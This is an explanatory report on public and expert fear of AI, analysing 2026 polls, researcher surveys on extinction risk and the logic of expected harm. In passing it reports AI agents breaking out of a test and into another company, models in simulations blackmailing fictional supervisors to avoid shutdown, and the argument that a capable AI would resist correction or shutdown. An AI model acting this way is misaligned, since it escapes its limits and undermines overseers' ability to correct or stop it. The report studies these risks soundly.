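# Public fear of AI: whether scientists take it seriously, and how much concern prompts action

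## The dangers people fear and the people who judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Most current worry is about general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can do many kinds of task. People in the field call the most capable current systems frontier models. Public fears about AI range from losing a job to human extinction, and the people best placed to judge these dangers disagree about which of them deserve attention.

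Public fear of AI raises three questions: whether scientists take it seriously, why people who say they are worried so often wait until the danger affects them before they act, and what level of risk should prompt a society to act. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a scientist can take the fear seriously but think the risk is too small to justify stopping anything. Governments can also delay action even when they accept that the risk is large.

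Events in 2026 made all three pressing. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. It covered evidence up to December 2025. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September AI companies had disclosed several cyberattacks that their systems carried out during tests, including a break-in by about 700 OpenAI agents at another AI firm. It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of grave danger and calling for slower development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* described an autumn poll in which 64% of US adults thought the pace was too fast. President Donald Trump, however, resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would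 gain.

### What "fear of AI" covers

Many people fear for their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the poll's reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running the interstate around the clock and his own job gone. The evidence up to late 2025 partly supports his fear. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect lower employment and wages.

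False information is a separate worry. In experiments, text from AI systems has changed people's beliefs as effectively as text by human writers. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of manipulation but no widespread use when they wrote.

Misuse by criminals and states has a longer record. Fraudsters and blackmailers use AI to produce their material, and groups linked to governments use it in cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. Weapons are the graver case, but the evidence is indirect, unlike the evidence of fraud. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. That is alarming even if nobody has built such a weapon.

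People often raise harm to children in conversation, but the technical literature discusses it much less. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments, told the same reporters that she was deeply concerned about its effects on her pupils' generation. The nearest evidence in the international review is about "companion" apps, which simulate a friend or partner and have tens of millions of users. A small share of those users show more loneliness and less contact with other people, but this finding covers users in general and is limited evidence about children.

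The review's glossary defines loss of human control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI's agents got past one barrier when they broke out of a test, but that is far from leaving people with no way to regain control. ABC11 also noted that the companies had deliberately removed safeguards to test the limits of their systems. Still, the break-ins showed that the barrier around a test can fail.

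The last danger is extinction, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause it. In the first, AI lowers the expertise needed to make, say, a pathogen deadlier than any in nature, and someone releases it. The second, which is argued in steps, involves AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

1. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, so the goal it ends up with may differ from the one they intended.
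2. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to do both. Specialists call this instrumental convergence.
3. A system able to improve its own abilities might pass human intelligence quickly.
4. When its makers then tried to correct it or turn it off, it would resist, and it would be better at resisting than they were at correcting.

Each step is open to dispute, and much of the argument depends on the third. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the cycle of self-improvement is feasible, though he gave the scenario some credence. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted it because chips and good data are in short supply. He found it more plausible that a malicious person would use AI to make a weapon.

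Swoboda and colleagues show that critics and proponents alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They would reserve "existential risk" for extinction. The broader definition, which also includes a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, better fits the main survey of AI researchers, because its question combined the two outcomes. Under either definition, an accident that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Extinction and loss of control can also happen separately. An engineered pathogen could kill everyone while every AI system did exactly as its user told it, and people could lose control of their future and live on.

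The evidence is weaker for the more severe dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that crime, false information and threats to critical systems already show up in incidents. The case that AI could cause human extinction rests on theory, laboratory studies and extrapolation. Whether fear of AI is justified therefore depends on the danger, and a person could be right about fraud and wrong about extinction, or the reverse.

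### Four kinds of scientist

The word "scientists" is just as loose. In this debate it refers to at least four groups: AI researchers at universities, employees of AI companies, specialists in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), and researchers who study how technology affects society. These groups focus on different things and have different things to gain or lose.

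University researchers work mostly from published methods and experiments. They do not depend on selling a product, although anyone who has spent a career on a technology has some reason to think well of it. Many have had little exposure to the arguments about extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics. Of the academics, 70% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

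Company employees can see unreleased models and the results of internal tests, which outsiders cannot. Their employers have commercial reasons to keep much of that private, and Bengio and colleagues note that competition can lead companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. A warning from inside a company therefore deserves closer attention, because it appears to go against the speaker's interest. Some critics suspect instead that talk of distant disaster serves companies by drawing attention away from the harm they do now.

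Safety specialists study failures that mostly have not happened yet, relying on theory and staged tests. In simulations mentioned in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, models attempted to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, told the broadcaster that superintelligent AI built with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". People who hold that view are likely to choose this work, which would lose much of its point if the danger proved unreal. But safety specialists are less united than they look from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 of them, reports more opposition to the standard picture of an AI takeover than the interviewer had expected.

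Researchers on technology and society start with the people already affected. In a keynote speech described in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that AI researchers keep discussing mass unemployment and human extinction but overlook nearer-term problems such as addiction to chatbots. The University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* divides the debate into an "AI safety" camp, concerned with large catastrophes, and an "AI ethics" camp, concerned with more immediate effects. This division is roughly right, but many people fit neither camp or both. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international review, is a university professor and one of the best-known advocates for AI safety.

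Field asked safety researchers, academics and industry staff whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The sample is weak, because only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and at most ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the ideas of AI safety, and concludes that the first step should be to teach those ideas. But the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who already fear a disaster have more reason to read about it.

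The dangers experts name reflect their training as well as their employer. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* recounts how the magazine WIRED asked a panel of experts about the dangers of AI in 2026. A biologist named dangerous pathogens, a computer scientist named cyberattacks, and the co-founder of an economic campaign group named the effects of automation on workers. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, named the use of AI in running nuclear systems, and objected that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Most of the panel agreed that protective measures are falling behind the technology.

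### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Part of the disagreement arises because engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk, and most people do not. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, while risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk this way, and so does the international product safety standard that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives a language model that produces biased text as an example of a hazard. To state the risk, an assessor must add how likely the text is to hurt someone and how badly, so two people can agree on the hazard and still differ widely on the risk.

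The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them. For each possible harmful event *E*, take its probability *P(E)* and its severity *s(E)*, and add up the products:

expected harm = Σ *P(E)* × *s(E)*

Suppose a faulty type of boiler has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 10 people, and a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 1,000,000. The expected harm is the same for both, at 1 death a year (0.1 × 10 for the boiler and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 for the laboratory).

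Few people would treat them as equal, and it is not obvious that they should. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this a blind spot of expected harm, because an extremely severe disaster can be rated a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. They describe an alternative in which a regulator first identifies the systems that could do the worst damage and only then estimates how likely that damage is. The order changes which systems face strict rules. They read the AI Act as already leaning this way, since it bans some uses of AI, with exceptions, based on the severity of the harm alone.

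### Measured rates and subjective probabilities

All of this assumes that someone can supply the probability, which is possible for aircraft. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights during 2025, or 1.32 per million. Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade earlier. These rates can be measured because flights are numerous and broadly alike, and because IATA applies a written definition of an accident that specifies the minimum weight of the aircraft and the cost of the damage.

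Even a measured rate needs careful interpretation. A risk of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights is negligible for a passenger on a single flight, but over a year's traffic it comes to about seven fatal accidents, and 2025 had eight. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about AI, where the chance that any given conversation does harm may be tiny even though the chance that at least one does harm this year is high. The worst events are also the hardest to capture in an average. In 2025, two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths on board.

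Nothing like this exists for human extinction, which has never happened, and we have no set of similar worlds in which to count how often it does. A strict frequentist, who takes probability to be the share of past trials in which an event occurred, would have to put it at zero. Gasiola and colleagues have reason to distrust this method, partly because a company could also arrive at zero by deliberately collecting no data. A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, starting from a prior estimate and revising it as evidence comes in, and so can give a figure above zero for something that has never happened. Such a figure is a subjective probability. It may rest on careful reasoning, but it is a judgement, and another careful person may judge differently.

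Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale. Field cites one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with very high answers must have pulled the average up. People who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their median fell between 40% and 60%. They chose to attend, so they aren't a representative sample, but these estimates still depend on who is asked, unlike an airline's accident rate.

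People disagree about what governments should do with such numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the numbers are speculation presented as measurement. They point out that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much effort on alien invasion. A reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends putting beliefs into numbers because it makes forecasters accountable, since people can see over time who tends to be right. That works only for questions that are eventually settled. The survey question set no date, so a forecaster who says "no" can never be proved right, and if "yes" is correct, there may be nobody left to confirm it. The best available check is how well the same people forecast nearer-term questions about AI, but it is uncertain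 how much that skill carries over to the survey question.

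## What the public fears and how strongly

Wording matters just as much in polls of the general public. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These figures are compatible because Quinnipiac asked people how worried they were, while the October pollsters asked how great they thought the risk was.

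Polls on AI measure four things, which news stories tend to conflate. Concern is how worried people say they are. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the harm is. Salience is how high AI ranks among the problems they think important, and pollsters measure it best by letting people name the problems themselves. Support for action is whether they favour a step such as slowing development.

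A person can think the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority and still worry little about AI day to day. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults about a public statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. It estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement, and that 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults must have held both views. The two views are compatible, just as many people think their government should prepare for a pandemic but go months without worrying about one.

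### Concern

Concern about AI has grown for several years. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples, and in every one more people are negative about AI than positive. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Fox News polled registered voters in December 2025 and found 63% extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

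*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Quinnipiac's next figure, published at the end of September, was 53%, even though over the summer and early autumn OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and the heads of AI firms had called for a slowdown.

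The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society. The poll covered the four days to 20 September, and the figure was up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March 2026. With 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, a rise that small could be chance. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. That question measures opinion of the companies as well as of the technology, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

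How lopsided opinion looks depends partly on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 11% called AI's impact positive, and half were unsure or did not answer. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. The questions are not identical, but many people in the middle seem to lean towards approval when pressed to choose. Negative views still lead under each wording, but the five-to-one ratio is much less secure.

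People are more afraid of humans misusing AI than of AI acting alone. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking in a poll with the survey firm YouGov, although most people in that poll worried about both.

They also fear more for the country than for themselves. In the March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The October poll has a similar gap, with 50% of respondents calling AI good for them personally. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* describes the same pattern in a 2023 Quinnipiac poll, in which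 54% thought AI would threaten humanity, while 77% of employed respondents had little or no concern about AI replacing them.

### Perceived likelihood

Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is true only if "a risk" can mean a very small one. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 may still be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which a person can answer without estimating the chance.

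The October pollsters asked about the size of several risks. Of the adults who answered, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Extinction came last of these, though a third (33%) still rated the risk as high, with Democrats (40%) more likely to do so than Republicans (24%). Far more people saw a high risk of hacking, which has already happened, than of extinction, which would be worse but is predicted from theory and extrapolation.

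In mid-September, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico, using a graded scale to measure how much risk they thought AI posed to humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is the sum of these three groups, 63%. But the largest group chose "moderate", the mildest of the three answers, and people could interpret that word very differently.

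People's answers about extinction from AI depend on whether they are asked for a percentage or offered verbal options. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. Two months earlier, when the organisation offered verbal options, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Many people probably write 10% or 15% when they mean "a small chance", since opinion is very unlikely to have moved so far in two months. This is one reason not to compare the public's median with the 5% that AI researchers gave. Rethink Priorities also warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what the percentages imply.

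### Slowing AI and stopping it

Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI in autumn 2026, and each worded the question differently. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing "too quickly" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

| Pollster | Date and sample (US adults) | Answers on the pace of AI | Reported by |
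|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 online | Pause to reduce risks 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% | The Blaze |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 | Slow down, but very few would stop completely | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 online | Slowing would be good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 online and by telephone | Too quickly 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% | Labow; Los Angeles Times |
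| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Slow down 47%, stop until safety can be evaluated 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Support for a halt varies widely with the wording. CBS News found very few people who would stop AI completely, but in the same week Public First found that 48% favoured a pause. Quinnipiac found 30% support for a halt. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found the most support, with just under two-thirds backing an immediate pause until safety is proven.

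These questions differ in several ways. "Completely" suggests permanence, whereas a pause is supposed to end. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which would exclude ordinary chatbots. It also let people choose a slowdown instead, and 47% did. According to The Blaze, Public First's respondents could only choose to pause, continue or say they did not know, so the pause was the closest option for anyone who wanted AI to go more slowly. The polls also used different samples. A better test of the wording would randomly assign each version to part of the same sample. Even so, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between CBS News and Public First.

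Pollsters can also word a question so that disagreeing is awkward. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", a wording that makes it hard to disagree without seeming to accept mistakes. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 poll that gave respondents an argument for each side before asking. In that poll, 47% preferred slowing down, 24% preferred speeding up and 29% took neither side. Slowing down therefore led by about two to one, but without a majority, on what is probably the fairest of these questions. The poll predates the events of 2026.

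Most people still favor caution on AI when a poll mentions competition with China or other countries. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or put speed first. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Fox News offered staying ahead of countries like China as a reason to move fast, and about 20% of voters chose that option. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. Mentioning a rival therefore seems to increase support for speed somewhat, perhaps by one adult in eight.

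The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path, asked another version of the question in 2024. According to TIME, 50% of voters wanted the US to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to outpace China. In this version, the safety option meant restricting every country, which may be why it drew less support.

Most respondents to a CBS News poll thought that the US must develop AI faster than China and also wanted AI development to slow down, though they did not have to choose between the two. The Los Angeles Times reports that in separate ratings in an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same of competing with China. These ratings show which aim respondents value more, but not what they would give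 up if a slowdown let China move ahead.

### How high AI ranks

All of these pollsters brought up AI themselves. To find out how often people think of it unaided, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It asked them to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 9% would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events reached 25%.

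In 2023 the polling firm YouGov showed the British public a list of possible causes of human extinction and let people pick up to three. AI got 17%, almost double its share in the open question. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Climate change did worse on YouGov's list (38%) than in the open question, so a general effect of listing cannot explain the difference for AI.

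The Existential Risk Observatory, another organisation that studies such dangers, also used an open question, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Those shares are hard to reconcile with Americans' median estimate of a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, since anyone who believed that figure should find few dangers more pressing. Either people do not firmly believe their estimates or they seldom think about them.

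The British survey measured how AI ranks among causes of extinction, but a respondent could name AI and still care far more about rent or hospital waiting lists. The best American evidence on how an issue ranks among all national problems is a question Gallup has asked for decades about the country's top problem. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% answered "terrorism" in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gives an idea of how many people name a fear when it dominates public life. By August 2026 terrorism was below 1%, and the economy and the government had taken its place. The article does not mention AI. We can't tell from this how many people named AI, but the article would probably have mentioned an issue named by a fifth of the country.

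In May 2026, Pew asked a slightly different question, about how big a problem various issues were for the nation. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) emphasizes the cost of living, the cost of government, and money in politics.

There are signs that AI's salience rose in 2026. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. After the midterm elections, the same pollsters asked which issues Democrats should focus on when they took over Congress. Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump* reports that in the 6–9 November poll, 67% wanted a focus on lowering health care costs, 62% on ending the war in Iran and 52% on regulating AI. The 52% is a sizable share for an issue that GZERO Media left out of its account of the nation's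 worries in August.

But the pollsters themselves named AI, and respondents could back as many issues as they liked. The question was about a newly elected Congress, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with. The Gallup figures reported by GZERO Media also stop in August, before the September warnings. AI probably did rise as a public concern in the autumn, from a low starting point, but we could only tell how far from answers to the same open-ended question before and after September.

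### What a majority for slowing shows

The public's preference for slower AI development appears in both parties and in polls by news organisations, universities and advocacy groups. It also predates the alarms of 2026. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and only 2.5% thought it was too slow.

Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but this does not show how much people would give up for a slowdown. Anyone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would not see slower development as a sacrifice. A harder test would be to ask people how long they would wait for something they want, such as the medical discoveries that many of CBS News' respondents expected from AI.

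Supporters of a slowdown also disagree on who should bring it about. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of the issue in November, though voters can disapprove without supporting any particular law.

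It is also unclear how many would act on their preference. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy described the other candidate as "more go, go, go". These hypothetical candidates differed only on AI, but real candidates also disagree about taxes, abortion and the war.

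Nearly three-quarters of voters in the same poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats. Malloy attributed this to worries about the environment, noise and energy use. People can oppose construction for those reasons without fearing AI itself, so opposition to a data centre doesn't necessarily indicate a fear of losing control to machines.

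People can want a slowdown without expecting one. The Future of Life Institute found that a majority of Americans believe superhuman AI will be developed, although most want strong safeguards. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

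## What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers expect more good from AI than the public does, but in the latest large survey about half of them put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. In another large survey, only about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. These results are compatible because the first survey asked how likely such a disaster was, while the second asked what worried researchers most.

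AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 people responded in October 2023. It published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

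A team at University College London (UCL) ran the other large survey in June and July 2024. The team took names from an online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review, which let it reach people in companies as well as universities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports the findings.

| | AI Impacts 2023 | AI Impacts 2024 | UCL |
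|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | October 2023 | December 2024 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Invitations sent | About 20,000 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Stated response rate | 15% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Analysed responses as a share of invitations | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | Probability of extinction or similar | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
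| Main result | Median 5% | Median 10% | 3% named existential risk |

UCL's 7.6% response rate counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, which is why AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its own methods, puts UCL's rate at 4%. On the same basis, AI Impacts' 2024 rate drops from 10% to 8%, because it removed people it had invited by mistake. Low rates are normal for invitation lists this long, but the people who answered may think differently from those who didn't.

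### Estimates of the worst outcome

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about half the respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The other respondents got one of two narrower versions, which asked about the same outcome within 100 years or as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI.

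One of the narrower versions had a median of 10%, twice that of the general question. The two estimates cannot both be right, because a disaster from any cause at any time is at least as likely as one from a single cause or in a single century. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. But random groups of this size should have similar opinions, so much of the gap must come from the wording or from people's habit of answering in round numbers.

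The median answer to the general question rose to 10% in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That was double the median 14 months earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer either 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half choose 10% or above. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, the share was 51% when AI Impacts combined the answers to all three versions. Concern probably grew a little, although the response rate also fell between the two surveys, and a different mix of people may have answered.

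Not everyone who gave a high answer had extinction in mind, and several respondents wrote in comments that they were thinking of other disasters. Aaron Scher told TVW that the median view among these researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but that figure also covers disempowerment. AI Impacts says that it cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to each outcome, and that there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low.

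### The thing that worries them most

UCL asked respondents to write down their greatest worry about AI, and 3,718 answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth at 3.4%, behind public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) and hype about it (5.1%).

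The ranking depends partly on how the team drew its categories. A further 4.0% named alignment and control (getting AI systems to act on human values and stay under human control), and 1.0% named the loss of human agency to automation. AI Impacts' question covered permanent disempowerment, so a fair comparison should include at least some of these answers. One answer could count in more than one category, so all three categories together come to at most 8.4%, which would be roughly level with misinformation.

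Karanam, who read and coded most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that more respondents worried about control than about extinction. Merging related categories would raise the count for harmful use by people as well as the count for control and extinction. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so harmful use stays well ahead.

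Researchers' worries also vary with what they expect AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, but UCL let respondents use their own definition. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Some researchers may rank extinction low because they doubt that anyone will build a machine capable of causing it.

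A majority of the researchers also thought technology companies have too much influence over what AI research is about, and two-thirds said the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Only one in four would let companies train AI on any publicly available text or image.

### How 5% and 3% can both be true

Suppose 33 researchers answer both surveys as follows.

| Number of researchers | Chance each gives to extinction or similar | How many name it as their greatest worry |
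|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 0 |
| 8 | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 1 |

When 33 people's estimates of the probability of extinction are put in order, the median is the 17th, which is 5%. One of the 33 (3%) names existential risk as their greatest worry. The others might name fraud, propaganda or unemployment. The median would still be 5% if all 33 had named extinction, because the probability someone gives to a danger does not determine where it ranks among their worries.

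Researchers may answer this way because criminals are already using AI to cheat people, whereas someone who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it will probably never happen.

But the combination is odd if researchers rank dangers by expected harm. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible estimate for fraud. Even if only a tenth of that 5% referred to literal extinction, the expected deaths would still be 40 million. Researchers who answer 5% and then name misinformation must either rank dangers in some other way or not hold the 5% very firmly. The American public showed a similar gap between its estimates and the dangers it named unprompted.

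AI Impacts' survey supports the idea that the type of question matters more than the choice of researchers. In 2024 it also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion the share was 77%, and for powerful AI with badly set goals it was 46%. When asked about concern, these respondents, like UCL's, ranked false information above loss of control. The 46% is much higher than UCL's 3% because AI Impacts' respondents could express concern about every scenario, while UCL's had to pick one.

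### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts asks the wrong kind of question. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and gives them no chance to describe the risk in their own terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing, and cites critics who, like Tufekci, want more attention to present harms.

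The objection has some merit, because people asked for a percentage will usually give one. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave one group of people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given with the usual prompt. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their median of 5% would mean very little.

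AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of machines smarter than humans gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, which also makes a careless slip less likely. As far as Grace knows, nobody has seen the lightning effect more than once. These replies are reasonable, but AI Impacts could settle the matter by giving the lightning prompt to a random half of its next sample.

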